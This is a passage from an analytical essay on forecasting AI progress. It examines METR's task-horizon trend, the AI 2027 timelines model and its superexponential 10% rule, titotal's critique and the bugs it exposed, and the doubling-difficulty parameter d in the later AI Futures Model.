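Lifland also tests the premise with a thought experiment. Imagine that a company's human coders work 100 times faster than normal but have the usual time limits. If luck played no part in their work, they would finish every task early and have an infinite horizon. If luck does play a part, some attempts will fail, but the coders have time to start again. Suppose an attempt at normal speed succeeds with probability p, and the coders can make 100 independent attempts and recognise when one has worked. The probability that at least one succeeds is

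1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% whenever p is above about 1.6%. For coders who work a million times faster than normal, the threshold is only 1.6 in a million.

The exercise made Lifland more confident in infinite horizons, but it supports them only if p stays above that minimum for tasks of every length. Suppose p is 20% at 12 hours, roughly the rate for METR's contractors, and halves with every tenfold increase in length. The success rate of coders at 100 times normal speed would then fall below 80% on tasks longer than about 26 working years. At a million times normal speed, the limit would be beyond any practical length but still finite.

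The attempts may not be independent either, since someone who misunderstands a problem can repeat the same mistake in all 100 attempts. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up a program that takes a week to run.

### A thousand-year task

titotal asks what a thousand-year horizon would mean in practice. An immortal computer-science graduate would spend a thousand years on one task, with full internet access but no help from other people or language models. titotal first wrote that an AI able to do such tasks with 80% accuracy would be a superintelligence. Then readers pointed out that some existing software represents a thousand person-years of development, and titotal changed the verdict to "extremely powerful".

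The correction shows that the unit is ambiguous. A thousand programmers working for one year are not equivalent to one programmer working for a thousand years, because the team loses time to coordination and the lone programmer has to learn every specialty. An AI company could also run many copies of its AI at once, so the comparison depends on whether the copies count as one worker.

titotal also objects that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means doing tasks that people could finish only in infinite time. METR's definition doesn't require this. It requires only that the success rate stay above the threshold at every finite length. But the thousand-year example also suggests that AI could match the best human experts at some finite horizon, and this is harder to answer.

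METR's method of timing tasks supports that suggestion, because it counts only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles needed about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. METR's method would make the proof a seven-year task, even though many able mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten years would complete half the tasks that took successful people ten years, including many that most people would never complete. Such an AI might already qualify as AGI, and an ordinary exponential can reach a ten-year horizon.

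Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised a similar problem with Lifland in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, while an AI can do it 30% of the time. The AI's 50% horizon on such tasks is less than an hour, even though it is far better at them than people are. Lifland agreed that this is unintuitive. He prefers to define a task's length as the time a typical worker in the field would need if they kept trying until they succeeded.

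An AI can therefore beat people at every length without succeeding 80% of the time at every length. Opus 4.6 succeeds at about half of 12-hour tasks, and METR's contractors succeeded at more than a fifth. If beating people were the test, Opus 4.6 might already pass it on the longest tasks for which METR has good data. But METR considers the contractors' results artificially low because its pay scheme encouraged them to give up early on hard tasks. Better-motivated people could easily beat Opus 4.6.

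The online discussion of Kokotajlo's comment ended with a similar choice. The trend must eventually outrun an exponential if AGI by definition has an infinite horizon, but it doesn't have to if some finite horizon is enough to match the best humans. A participant who described the choice this way had become less confident in the argument from infinity and more interested in a separate argument about skills.

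### The argument from long-horizon skills

Kokotajlo had made that argument in the same comment. If an AI can only do tasks up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that starts to matter at that length. People have a finite number of skills that AI lacks, and he expects most of them to matter even on fairly short tasks. Going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks takes few new skills, while going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many. An AI that acquires skills at a constant rate will therefore extend its horizon faster and faster.

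Suppose an AI needs 80 new skills to get from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, 40 more to get to ten-hour tasks, 20 more for the next tenfold increase, and so on. If it learns 40 skills a year, the first increase takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The skills add up to 160, so after four years it has learned them all and task length is no longer an obstacle.

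Lifland identifies the later skills as planning, choosing promising directions, breaking problems down, and noticing and correcting mistakes, and calls them long-horizon agency. A person needs these skills to complete a long project, which involves splitting it into subtasks and attempting one at a time. If an attempt works, the person moves on to the next subtask, and if it fails, they try again or rethink the plan.

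Getting from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task. Getting from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks would depend more on long-horizon agency skills, which are similar across projects and used repeatedly within each one. An improvement in error correction, for example, would help with many steps of many tasks. Lifland therefore expects the later doublings to need less additional effective compute.

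He doesn't expect every measure of AI ability to behave this way. His best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. This would be equivalent to exponential growth in horizons.

Lifland calls the argument about skills an intuition pump, and he told AXRP that he had trouble stating it in a formally sound way. Error correction shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a fraction q of its steps and repairs a fraction c of its mistakes. In Ord's model its 50% horizon is then about

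0.69 / (q · (1 − c)) steps

Raising c, the share of mistakes the agent repairs, from 90% to 95% halves the unrepaired share and doubles the horizon. Raising it from 95% to 97.5% doubles the horizon again. If training adds one percentage point a month, the first doubling takes five months and the second takes two and a half. After ten months the agent repairs every mistake and has an infinite horizon. But if training halves the unrepaired share every five months, every doubling takes five months and the growth is exponential.

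Kokotajlo accepted that AI acquires many skills gradually and thought this changed little, but in this example, the meaning of learning "at a constant rate" determines whether the doubling time shrinks at all. The roughly constant doubling time from 2019 to 2024 fits proportional improvement better than improvement by fixed amounts, though an agent may improve differently once it corrects most of its mistakes.

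### Scarcer examples and feedback

The original *AI 2027* forecast estimated that getting from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as getting from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because it would require few additional skills. titotal checked that this agrees with the 10% rule. Each range covers roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about one half.

titotal doubts the estimate itself, even for people. An amateur can often do a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. The problem should be worse for language models, which learn from enormous numbers of examples, because the internet holds far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. Lifland and his co-forecasters had themselves said it was unclear whether the pattern they saw in people would carry over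 to AI, which so far had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

Feedback is also scarcer on long tasks. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the developer finds out only at the end of an attempt whether it succeeded. If the computing power an attempt uses is proportional to the task's length, one attempt at a 40-hour task uses as much as 40 attempts at one-hour tasks. To keep the number of attempts constant, the developer has to double its computing power whenever the tasks double in length. With this requirement alone, the horizon would grow exponentially, since every doubling would take the same multiple of computing power. If longer tasks also need more attempts, each doubling becomes harder than the last.

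Scarce examples and feedback matter less if skills transfer from shorter tasks. An AI that learns to plan and correct itself on day-long projects may need few examples of month-long ones. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought in 2024 that developers had done little training on long-horizon agency, and that a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. A reader who works on AI safety disagreed in a comment on Lifland's *Response*, and thought it more than 50% likely that superintelligence would need at least one more technical breakthrough, because the basic limits on long-term agency hadn't changed. Needing a breakthrough would make the forecast dates far more uncertain, whatever the shape of the curve.

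Nguyen and Fithian's results offer some evidence against the idea that later doublings get easier. Above 30 minutes, each doubling in task length adds about the same difficulty for AI. If each doubling required fewer new skills than the last, the added difficulty should already shrink among tasks of several hours. But their data contain few tasks longer than a day, so they can't show whether week-long or month-long tasks are different.

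### How soon the trend would bend

Lifland himself doesn't expect much easing at those lengths. Judging by his own coding projects, he thinks it becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. A four-month project seems to him to need much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, a larger difference than between a four-hour task and a one-hour task. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was just over an hour, about five doublings short of a 40-hour working week. At four months per doubling, horizons would enter Lifland's range only in late 2027.

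For the same reason, Lifland regards the apparent speed-up since 2024 as weak evidence for a shrinking doubling time. He says his belief that the doubling time will eventually shrink isn't very sensitive to past data. Noisy measurements therefore have little effect on that belief, but a few more years of exponential growth would also count only weakly against it.

He does make one prediction that METR's data could test sooner. If AI gets better at long-horizon agency, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, the slope β would shrink. With t in minutes, the formula is equivalent to

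p = σ(a − β · log t)

where a determines the success rate on one-minute tasks. The 50% horizon is e^(a/β) minutes, and the 80% horizon is e^((a − 1.39)/β) minutes. With a at 3.95, which means 98% success on one-minute tasks, and β at 0.6, these come close to METR's figures for Opus 4.6. The table keeps a fixed and lowers β in equal steps.

| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
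| 0.5 | 45 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 0.4 | 2 working months | 10 hours |
| 0.3 | 4 working years | 86 hours |
| 0.2 | 3,100 working years | 3 working years |

Each step produces more doublings than the one before, and both horizons become infinite when β reaches zero. A steady decline in β would therefore give superexponential growth without a sudden jump.

Lifland told AXRP that the flattening he has in mind doesn't seem to have started yet. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider for Opus 4.6 than it was for the 2025 models, but the extra width comes largely from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which is a different kind of flattening.

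Still, he has become more confident. He gave superexponential growth a 45% chance in the original forecast and now gives it about 90%, measured against effective compute rather than calendar time. The 90% includes curves that bend so slightly that they would be hard to distinguish from an exponential for many doublings. In calendar time, slower growth in computing power could hide the bend, and AI that speeds up AI research could exaggerate it.

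A forecast with a date needs a specific curve, and the arguments from infinity and from skills don't supply one. Lifland and his colleagues chose a constant percentage reduction per doubling because it was simple and reached infinity. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of different doublings without knowing what his estimates implied for the model, they didn't fit that rule and instead implied a gentler bend at short task lengths and a much sharper one at long lengths. He tried other curves but found none that was both better and comparably simple.

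Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well but project that the horizon would reach infinity in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend that more of them agreed how to extend.

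## How the AI 2027 forecast used a shrinking doubling time

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project turned Kokotajlo's 10% rule into a forecast with dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of five research supplements to *AI 2027*, estimated when a leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and interned part-time at METR. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also supplied estimates.

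An AI counts as a superhuman coder if a company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 copies, each doing a week's programming in 80 minutes. The copies don't have to decide which experiments are worth running. In *AI 2027*, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

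Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The first extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The second starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds the time needed to acquire everything such an AI would still lack. Each forecaster then adjusted the results for factors that neither method covers, such as geopolitics. The table gives the median arrival years, with 80% intervals in brackets.

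| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no estimate |
| RE-Bench plus remaining gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjustment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Both methods made 2027 one of the most likely years. In Lifland's version of the first method, 2026 was the most likely year, but the median was August 2027 because some runs ended decades later.

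### Extending METR's trend

The first method runs a simulation thousands of times and uses the spread of the resulting arrival dates as the forecast. Each run draws a doubling time, a required horizon and several other inputs from ranges the forecasters chose, and calculates one of those dates from these inputs.

Every run starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. They compromised between METR's long-run figure of seven months and faster recent trends, including a doubling time of 3.5 months since the start of 2024 that was based on only a few models.

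The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon required for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought it would need to handle real company projects that take the best engineers six months. He raised this to ten years for METR's tasks because they give clearer feedback than real work, and METR timed people who were less expert and new to the code. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, partly because METR's human contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. On Jurkovic's view, AI could be doing much of the coding at an AI company well before it can handle decade-long tasks.

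Once the horizon is long enough, the simulation adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap. It then shortens the total to account for AI's help with research, and subtracts about a month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

### The equation behind the 10% rule

Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated how the doubling time would change. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, exponential growth 45% and subexponential growth 10%. Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in the subexponential case, 10% more. They described the rule only in words, so titotal worked out the equation.

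Let T be the length of the first doubling and a the share by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T · (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − at/T) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon is the starting horizon H₀ multiplied by 2^n, which simplifies to

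H(t) = H₀ · (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, because ln(1 − a) is negative. As t approaches T/a, the expression in the first brackets approaches zero, and the horizon goes to infinity. With the forecast's central values and t in months, the equation becomes

H(t) = 15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029. After that date the equation gives no meaningful value, and when titotal entered the year 2030, the result was a complex number.

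The table shows how long each type of growth takes to reach the two required horizons, before any adjustment for cost, speed or AI's help with research. A working year is 2,000 hours, as in the forecast.

| Type of growth | Jurkovic: 1.5 months (250 hours) | Lifland: 10 years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
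| Each doubling 10% longer | 71 months | 168 months |

The time horizon Lifland requires for a superhuman coder is 80 times Jurkovic's. This puts their dates 28 months apart if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months apart if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Forecasters who agree on the shrinking doubling time can therefore arrive at similar dates even if they disagree widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

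Besides the speed-up in METR's data and the argument about skills, the forecasters gave a third reason for expecting the doubling time to shrink, which they later withdrew. Companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after training, and Grok 3, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, after only one. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that accounting for this shrinking delay would make the trend look more superexponential. But titotal pointed out that if older models had longer delays, companies finished them earlier than METR's chart shows, so progress since then has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed, and the forecast now labels the argument a mistake.

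### A date that ignores the starting point

Lifland and Jurkovic drew most of their inputs from ranges but fixed the shrinkage in doubling time at 10% per doubling. titotal found this hard to understand, since few inputs affect the forecast more. The horizon reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold after 51 months if the shrinkage is 5%, but after 22 months if it is 20%.

In a May 2025 update, Lifland added a range for the shrinkage, which moved his median by only one month. A range centred on 10% makes some runs earlier and others later, so it widens the forecast more than it shifts the median. The small change therefore doesn't show that 10% is the right centre.

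A more fundamental objection is that the date when the projected horizon becomes infinite, T/a, depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required one. According to titotal, a Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes almost 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would take more than 13 years. Under the 10% rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds delays the ten-year horizon by only eight months, because nearly all the additional doublings happen near the end of the 45 months, when each takes days or less. The runs with a constant or lengthening doubling time account for the later median.

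*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that the test should lengthen the initial doubling time as well as shorten the starting horizon. Lifland ties the difficulty of a doubling to what AI can already do, not to the date, so a much shorter horizon today should come with a much longer doubling time. This shifts the whole curve to the right. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years, and AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

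This answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast then depends heavily on the doubling time at a 15-minute horizon. If that is seven months instead of 4.5, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months, in early 2031. titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic needed a long-term trend but had estimated the pace of early 2025, which a burst of fast progress could distort. By December 2025, Lifland had raised his median estimate of the doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months. With the 10% rule unchanged, the horizon would become infinite 10 to 15 months later than first forecast.

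In the May update, Lifland also let the doubling time start shrinking partway through a run. It shrank from the start in only 25% of runs, but the chance that it had begun to shrink rose as horizons grew, because he considered the case for superexponential growth stronger at long horizons. titotal thought this made the model stranger. If growth is still exponential now, the recent speed-up in METR's data can't be evidence that the doubling time will shrink, which leaves only the argument about skills. Lifland now puts little weight on the speed-up.

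### Research speedups and the interpolation bug

In every run, AI's growing help with research also shortens the doubling time, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially over calendar time. titotal considered the label misleading, and Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that it applies before any automation of AI research. They used "exponential" to describe how the horizon grows with effective compute.

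The simulation measures progress in months at the 2024 pace. It treats half of this progress as coming from algorithms and half from computing power, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. Lifland's central estimates were that AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start of the forecast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The simulation has to fill in the values between these two. If x is the share of the required progress completed so far, the speedup V in the published code was

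V = 1.1 · (8.5 / 1.1)^x

Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the part of the speedup above 1:

V = 1 + 0.1 · (7.5 / 0.1)^x

The published code and the intended formula both start at a speedup of 1.1 and end at 8.5, but halfway through, the code gives 3.06 and the formula gives 1.87. In Lifland's median case, a superhuman coder needed roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Averaging the speedup, V, with 1, to represent computing power, turns those 60 months into about 31 calendar months with the bug in the published code and about 39 without it.

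titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards, which nobody on the project had tried before publication. The published formula puts the speedup in 2022 at around 0.6, as if AI tools had made research 40% slower than doing without them. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress between 3% and 30% faster over 2022 to 2024. titotal concluded that the equation had no justification. To give a speedup of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, it would need a final value of only 1.17, so a superhuman coder would hardly speed up research at all.

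Lifland attributed the result to the bug. The intended formula never falls below 1. Before checking the formula against earlier years, he collected estimates of past speedups from six people, including Kokotajlo and himself. The corrected values fell within the uncertainty range of those estimates. This is a weak test because nobody has measured the true speedups and several of the six had worked on the project.

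METR's past horizons provide a better test of the two versions. With the bug, the superexponential version fitted them poorly because it made past progress too slow, which put short horizons too far back in time. The exponential version looked reasonable. After the bug was fixed, the superexponential version fitted better than the exponential one. Without research speedups, the 10% rule puts a two-second horizon in mid-2019, while a constant 4.5-month doubling time puts it at the end of 2021. METR gives a two-second horizon for GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

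The *Response* attributes the good fit largely to luck, since Lifland and Jurkovic had never tested it. They also give little weight to models before GPT-3.5, because those models' horizons come from METR's very short tasks. That is reasonable, but the early models best separate the two curves, so without them the fit to the past is weak evidence about whether the doubling time is shrinking.

### The curve the public saw

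Most readers saw only a graph on the *AI 2027* website, not the simulation. The graph extended METR's horizons with a curve that bent steeply upward. Kokotajlo posted versions of it online, as did Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had rewritten the scenario to make it more engaging. When OpenAI's next models fell near the curve, Alexander presented this as support for the project's prediction. Kokotajlo called the new data consistent with the prediction but said it was far too early to tell.

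titotal found that the simulation hadn't produced this curve. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the forecast used 10%. The first version also plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Lifland confirmed that he had intended the curve as a rough illustration. When he compared it with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, it lay at the edge of their range.

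The project later found that the curve also didn't match its caption. Because of another bug, the 15% applied to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon, rather than to each doubling of the horizon. Lifland apologised for the bug and for not using a curve from the simulation, which he had planned to do but ran out of time.

His *Response* argues that the mistake made the forecast look less successful than it was. The public curve was higher in 2025 than a typical simulation run, so new models that landed on the curve had outperformed the simulation. This is a fair answer on the speed of progress, though the *Response* concedes that the new data gave little evidence about whether the doubling time was shrinking. The argument doesn't address titotal's complaint about the fit to earlier results. Readers saw a curve that closely followed METR's earlier results and could easily assume the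 model did too, but the superexponential runs in the published code fitted those results badly.

### Starting from RE-Bench

Lifland gave significantly more weight to the second method, which depends less on the shape of the curve. It begins when AI scores 1.5 on five of the seven RE-Bench problems, which Lifland and Jurkovic took as roughly the level of the best human. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts.

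To estimate when AI would reach this milestone, the forecasters fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of about 2.0, which reached a score of 1.5 in 2026. titotal objected that the ceiling was a guess. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data too, the curve had already almost levelled off and never reached 1.5. Lifland replied that METR's own estimates of achievable scores, and the scores people had already reached, justified a higher ceiling. This evidence does show that scores above 0.6 are possible, but not that AI will reach them soon.

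The simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster entered by hand, not the fitted curve. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal accused them of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, but withdrew the accusation after finding them in a table. He still argued that readers would assume the fit had produced the dates, and Lifland and Jurkovic have since clarified the text. Lifland largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and blamed a lack of time.

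After RE-Bench, the simulation adds a series of gaps, each with its own range. The table gives each gap's median in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
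| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* roughly accepts the RE-Bench dates but argues that an AI at that level might still be very far from a superhuman coder. Its forecasters differed most from the other two on work without feedback. RE-Bench lets participants check their score as they go, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that improves its work mainly by checking its score could struggle when there isn't one. Lifland shared some of this worry. Progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

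The shape of the growth curve affects only the first gap. Under Lifland's central values, the AI's horizon has to grow from just under three hours to about 90 hours, which takes five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a constant pace and about 12 under the 10% rule. The difference is small because the shrinkage compounds over only five doublings.

But the three-month doubling time already included some of the shrinkage. The forecasters had lowered it from 4.5 months, partly because superexponential growth would have shortened it by then, and they used the lower figure in the exponential runs too. At 4.5 months, the five doublings would take almost 23 months. Lifland said he had wanted one estimate to cover both exponential and superexponential growth, and agreed that this was not ideal.

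titotal also thought it pointless to guess a future horizon and doubling time when METR had current figures for both. Drawn on METR's chart, Lifland's exponential case looked as though AI would stand still for nearly two years and then start improving again. Part of this comes from a change of units. The second method measures horizons against top experts, who work faster than METR's contractors, so the same AI has a shorter horizon. Lifland estimated the difference at perhaps a factor of five. Adjusting for it would improve the fit of the superexponential case to recent data, but the exponential case would still fit poorly.

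The estimates for the remaining gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and titotal saw no good way to check them. In Lifland's forecast these gaps add up to 24.5 months, more than the horizon gap. Lifland later found a mistake in his reasoning about the speed and cost gap. He says that without it, his calculations would have given about 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on which data he used, instead of his median of 6.9 months (about 0.6 years).

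### What the corrections did to the dates

The project had offered to pay for useful criticism, and it gave titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Johnson's comments led to the May update, which moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which added 13 months, made further research effort yield less as the easier discoveries run out. Delaying the start of the shrinking doubling time in some runs added another five months.

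Fixing the bug titotal had found in the research speedups moved the median forecast nine months later, to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

These corrections moved the median by 27 months, mostly because of changes to how the model handled AI's help with research. The corrected model kept the disputed curve. Lifland then became more confident in some form of superexponential growth, although his forecast dates moved later. The forecast therefore depended heavily on assumptions that had attracted much less public attention than the 10% rule.

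### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal has no objection to rough models or to science fiction, but does object to presenting a rough model as rigorous research, attaching it to a gripping story and promoting it to a huge audience. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks, and titotal had seen some of them base life decisions on the forecast. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching existing data before anyone acts on it. titotal offered no rival forecast, on the grounds that one would be just as shaky, and advised people to make plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty about AI.

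The *Response* argues that people can't avoid acting on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to go to law school accepts years of costs for a career that AI might cut short. Anyone who ignores that possibility is in effect assuming that AGI is far off, and people who avoid every long commitment are acting as if it may be close. Lifland would rather adjust an explicit model by judgment than use judgment alone, and the *Response* says that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The project compares its work to the war games that armed forces run about Taiwan, which help planners prepare even though nobody expects them to predict a war accurately.

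Lifland agrees with the advice to plan for extreme uncertainty but finds it too vague to follow. It could mean assigning AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expect it very soon. These interpretations lead to quite different plans, and choosing between them requires at least a rough probability.

This is a good argument for making estimates, but it doesn't show how much any one model should change those estimates. The *Response* calls large errors normal in a young field, citing an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Correcting some of that model's main inputs moved its median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. If ten-year corrections are normal, readers have good reason to treat any single model's median with caution.

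The forecast also had less influence on the story than many readers supposed. When Lifland began drafting the scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. It had moved to 2028 by publication, but the story kept its dates because changing them would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines supplement mainly explained the team's reasoning. This weakens titotal's case against the scenario, since an error in the simulation doesn't refute views formed largely on other grounds. But the simulation is also equally weakened as evidence for the scenario, because its inputs were chosen by forecasters who already expected AGI around 2027.

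The forecasters and their critics come closest to agreeing on how the project should have described its work. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* originally opened without a warning about how much it relied on judgment. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

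Publishing the model allowed other people to find its mistakes, as the *Response* points out, and the AI Futures Project used what they found. The project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), has no RE-Bench step, and its simulation starts in 2012 so that anyone can compare its results with what actually happened. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* forecast did.

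## How one parameter moves the dates in the AI Futures Model

The 2025 forecast assigned separate probabilities to a shrinking, a constant and a lengthening doubling time. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the three cases with a single number, d, the doubling difficulty growth factor. It is the difficulty of each doubling of the task horizon divided by the difficulty of the previous doubling. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential if it is 1, and subexponential if it is above 1. Anyone can change d with a slider on the model's website.

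The model has 33 parameters. The project says that data support only some of their values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The value of d is one of these guesses, and few of the others move the dates as much.

### How the model uses the horizon

The new model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates when a leading company will have that much, instead of extending the trend directly to a date as before. The definition of an Automated Coder is also more precise. Using 5% of the company's computing power, an Automated Coder must get as much coding done on its own as all the company's human coders would without AI.

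One of the modellers explains the procedure in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), as posted on the forum LessWrong. The modellers first convert METR's trend from one over release dates to one over effective compute. They then extend it, with each doubling of the horizon requiring d times as much growth in effective compute as the last, until the horizon reaches the length they think an Automated Coder needs. They use the effective compute at that point as the requirement for an Automated Coder.

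The requirement also determines how much AI helps with research along the way. The modellers assume that the share of coding tasks AI can automate follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. They fix the curve at two points, their estimate of how much AI helps coders today and full automation at the requirement. A lower d brings the Automated Coder closer because less effective compute is needed and because AI takes over coding tasks sooner, which speeds up the research that produces more effective compute.

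One reader of the announcement thought calendar time would forecast better than effective compute until shortly before coding is automated. He cited a plot he had made with Anthropic's Claude, in which semiconductor progress up to 2010 followed calendar time slightly more closely than it followed cumulative investment. Another reader cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Kokotajlo replied that if a massive change in investment would break the trend, a moderate one should bend it. That seems right, and it matters because the modellers expect growth in computing power to slow.

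### The arithmetic of d

Let e be the effective compute needed for the first doubling, counted in factors of ten. The geometric series behind the 10% rule then gives the total for n doublings:

e · (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, the total is e · n. When d is below 1, the total cannot exceed e / (1 − d), however many doublings it covers. At the median value of 0.92, reaching an infinite horizon requires only 12.5 times as much as the first doubling.

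If effective compute grows steadily, each tenfold increase takes the same time, so the formula also gives times in months. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings extend a horizon of 12 hours, METR's 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6, to about six working years. Eighteen doublings extend a horizon of one hour, roughly the 80% figure for Opus 4.6, to about 130 working years. The AI Futures Model uses 80% horizons, and Lifland's median requirement for an Automated Coder is 125 years.

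| d | 10 doublings | 18 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 months | 72 months | never |
| 0.99 | 38 months | 66 months | 400 months |
| 0.92 | 28 months | 39 months | 50 months |
| 0.85 | 21 months | 25 months | 27 months |

With a d of 0.99, the horizon takes 33 years to become infinite, and the first ten doublings finish less than two months earlier than they would under exponential growth, so being certain that d is below 1 hardly narrows the forecast.

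### Where 0.92 comes from

The arguments about infinite horizons and long-horizon skills don't give a value for d. Lifland estimated it from his own comparisons of task lengths. Comparing hours with weeks implied a d of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7.

The median of 0.92 is close to the milder of these estimates, and a single d can't reproduce both. Suppose d is 0.93 until the horizon reaches a 40-hour week and 0.7 from then on. Starting from one hour, with a first doubling of four months, the horizon reaches a week after about 18 months, almost exactly as it would with a constant d of 0.92. But it becomes infinite 27 months from the start instead of 50. Observations up to a one-week horizon would barely distinguish these two paths.

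The simulations draw d from a range that includes values above 1, which accounts for uncertainty about its size. But each simulation holds d constant as horizons grow, although Lifland's own comparisons suggest that it changes.

Kokotajlo didn't base his value of d on the recent speed-up in METR's trend either. In December he thought the speed-up probably wasn't the start of a superexponential rise, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and there is no theoretical reason to expect a finite-time singularity in those. He thought a temporary boost from reinforcement learning was more likely the cause. He still considered it plausible, though unlikely, that this was the rise that should come a year or two before horizons go to infinity.

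### How far the dates move

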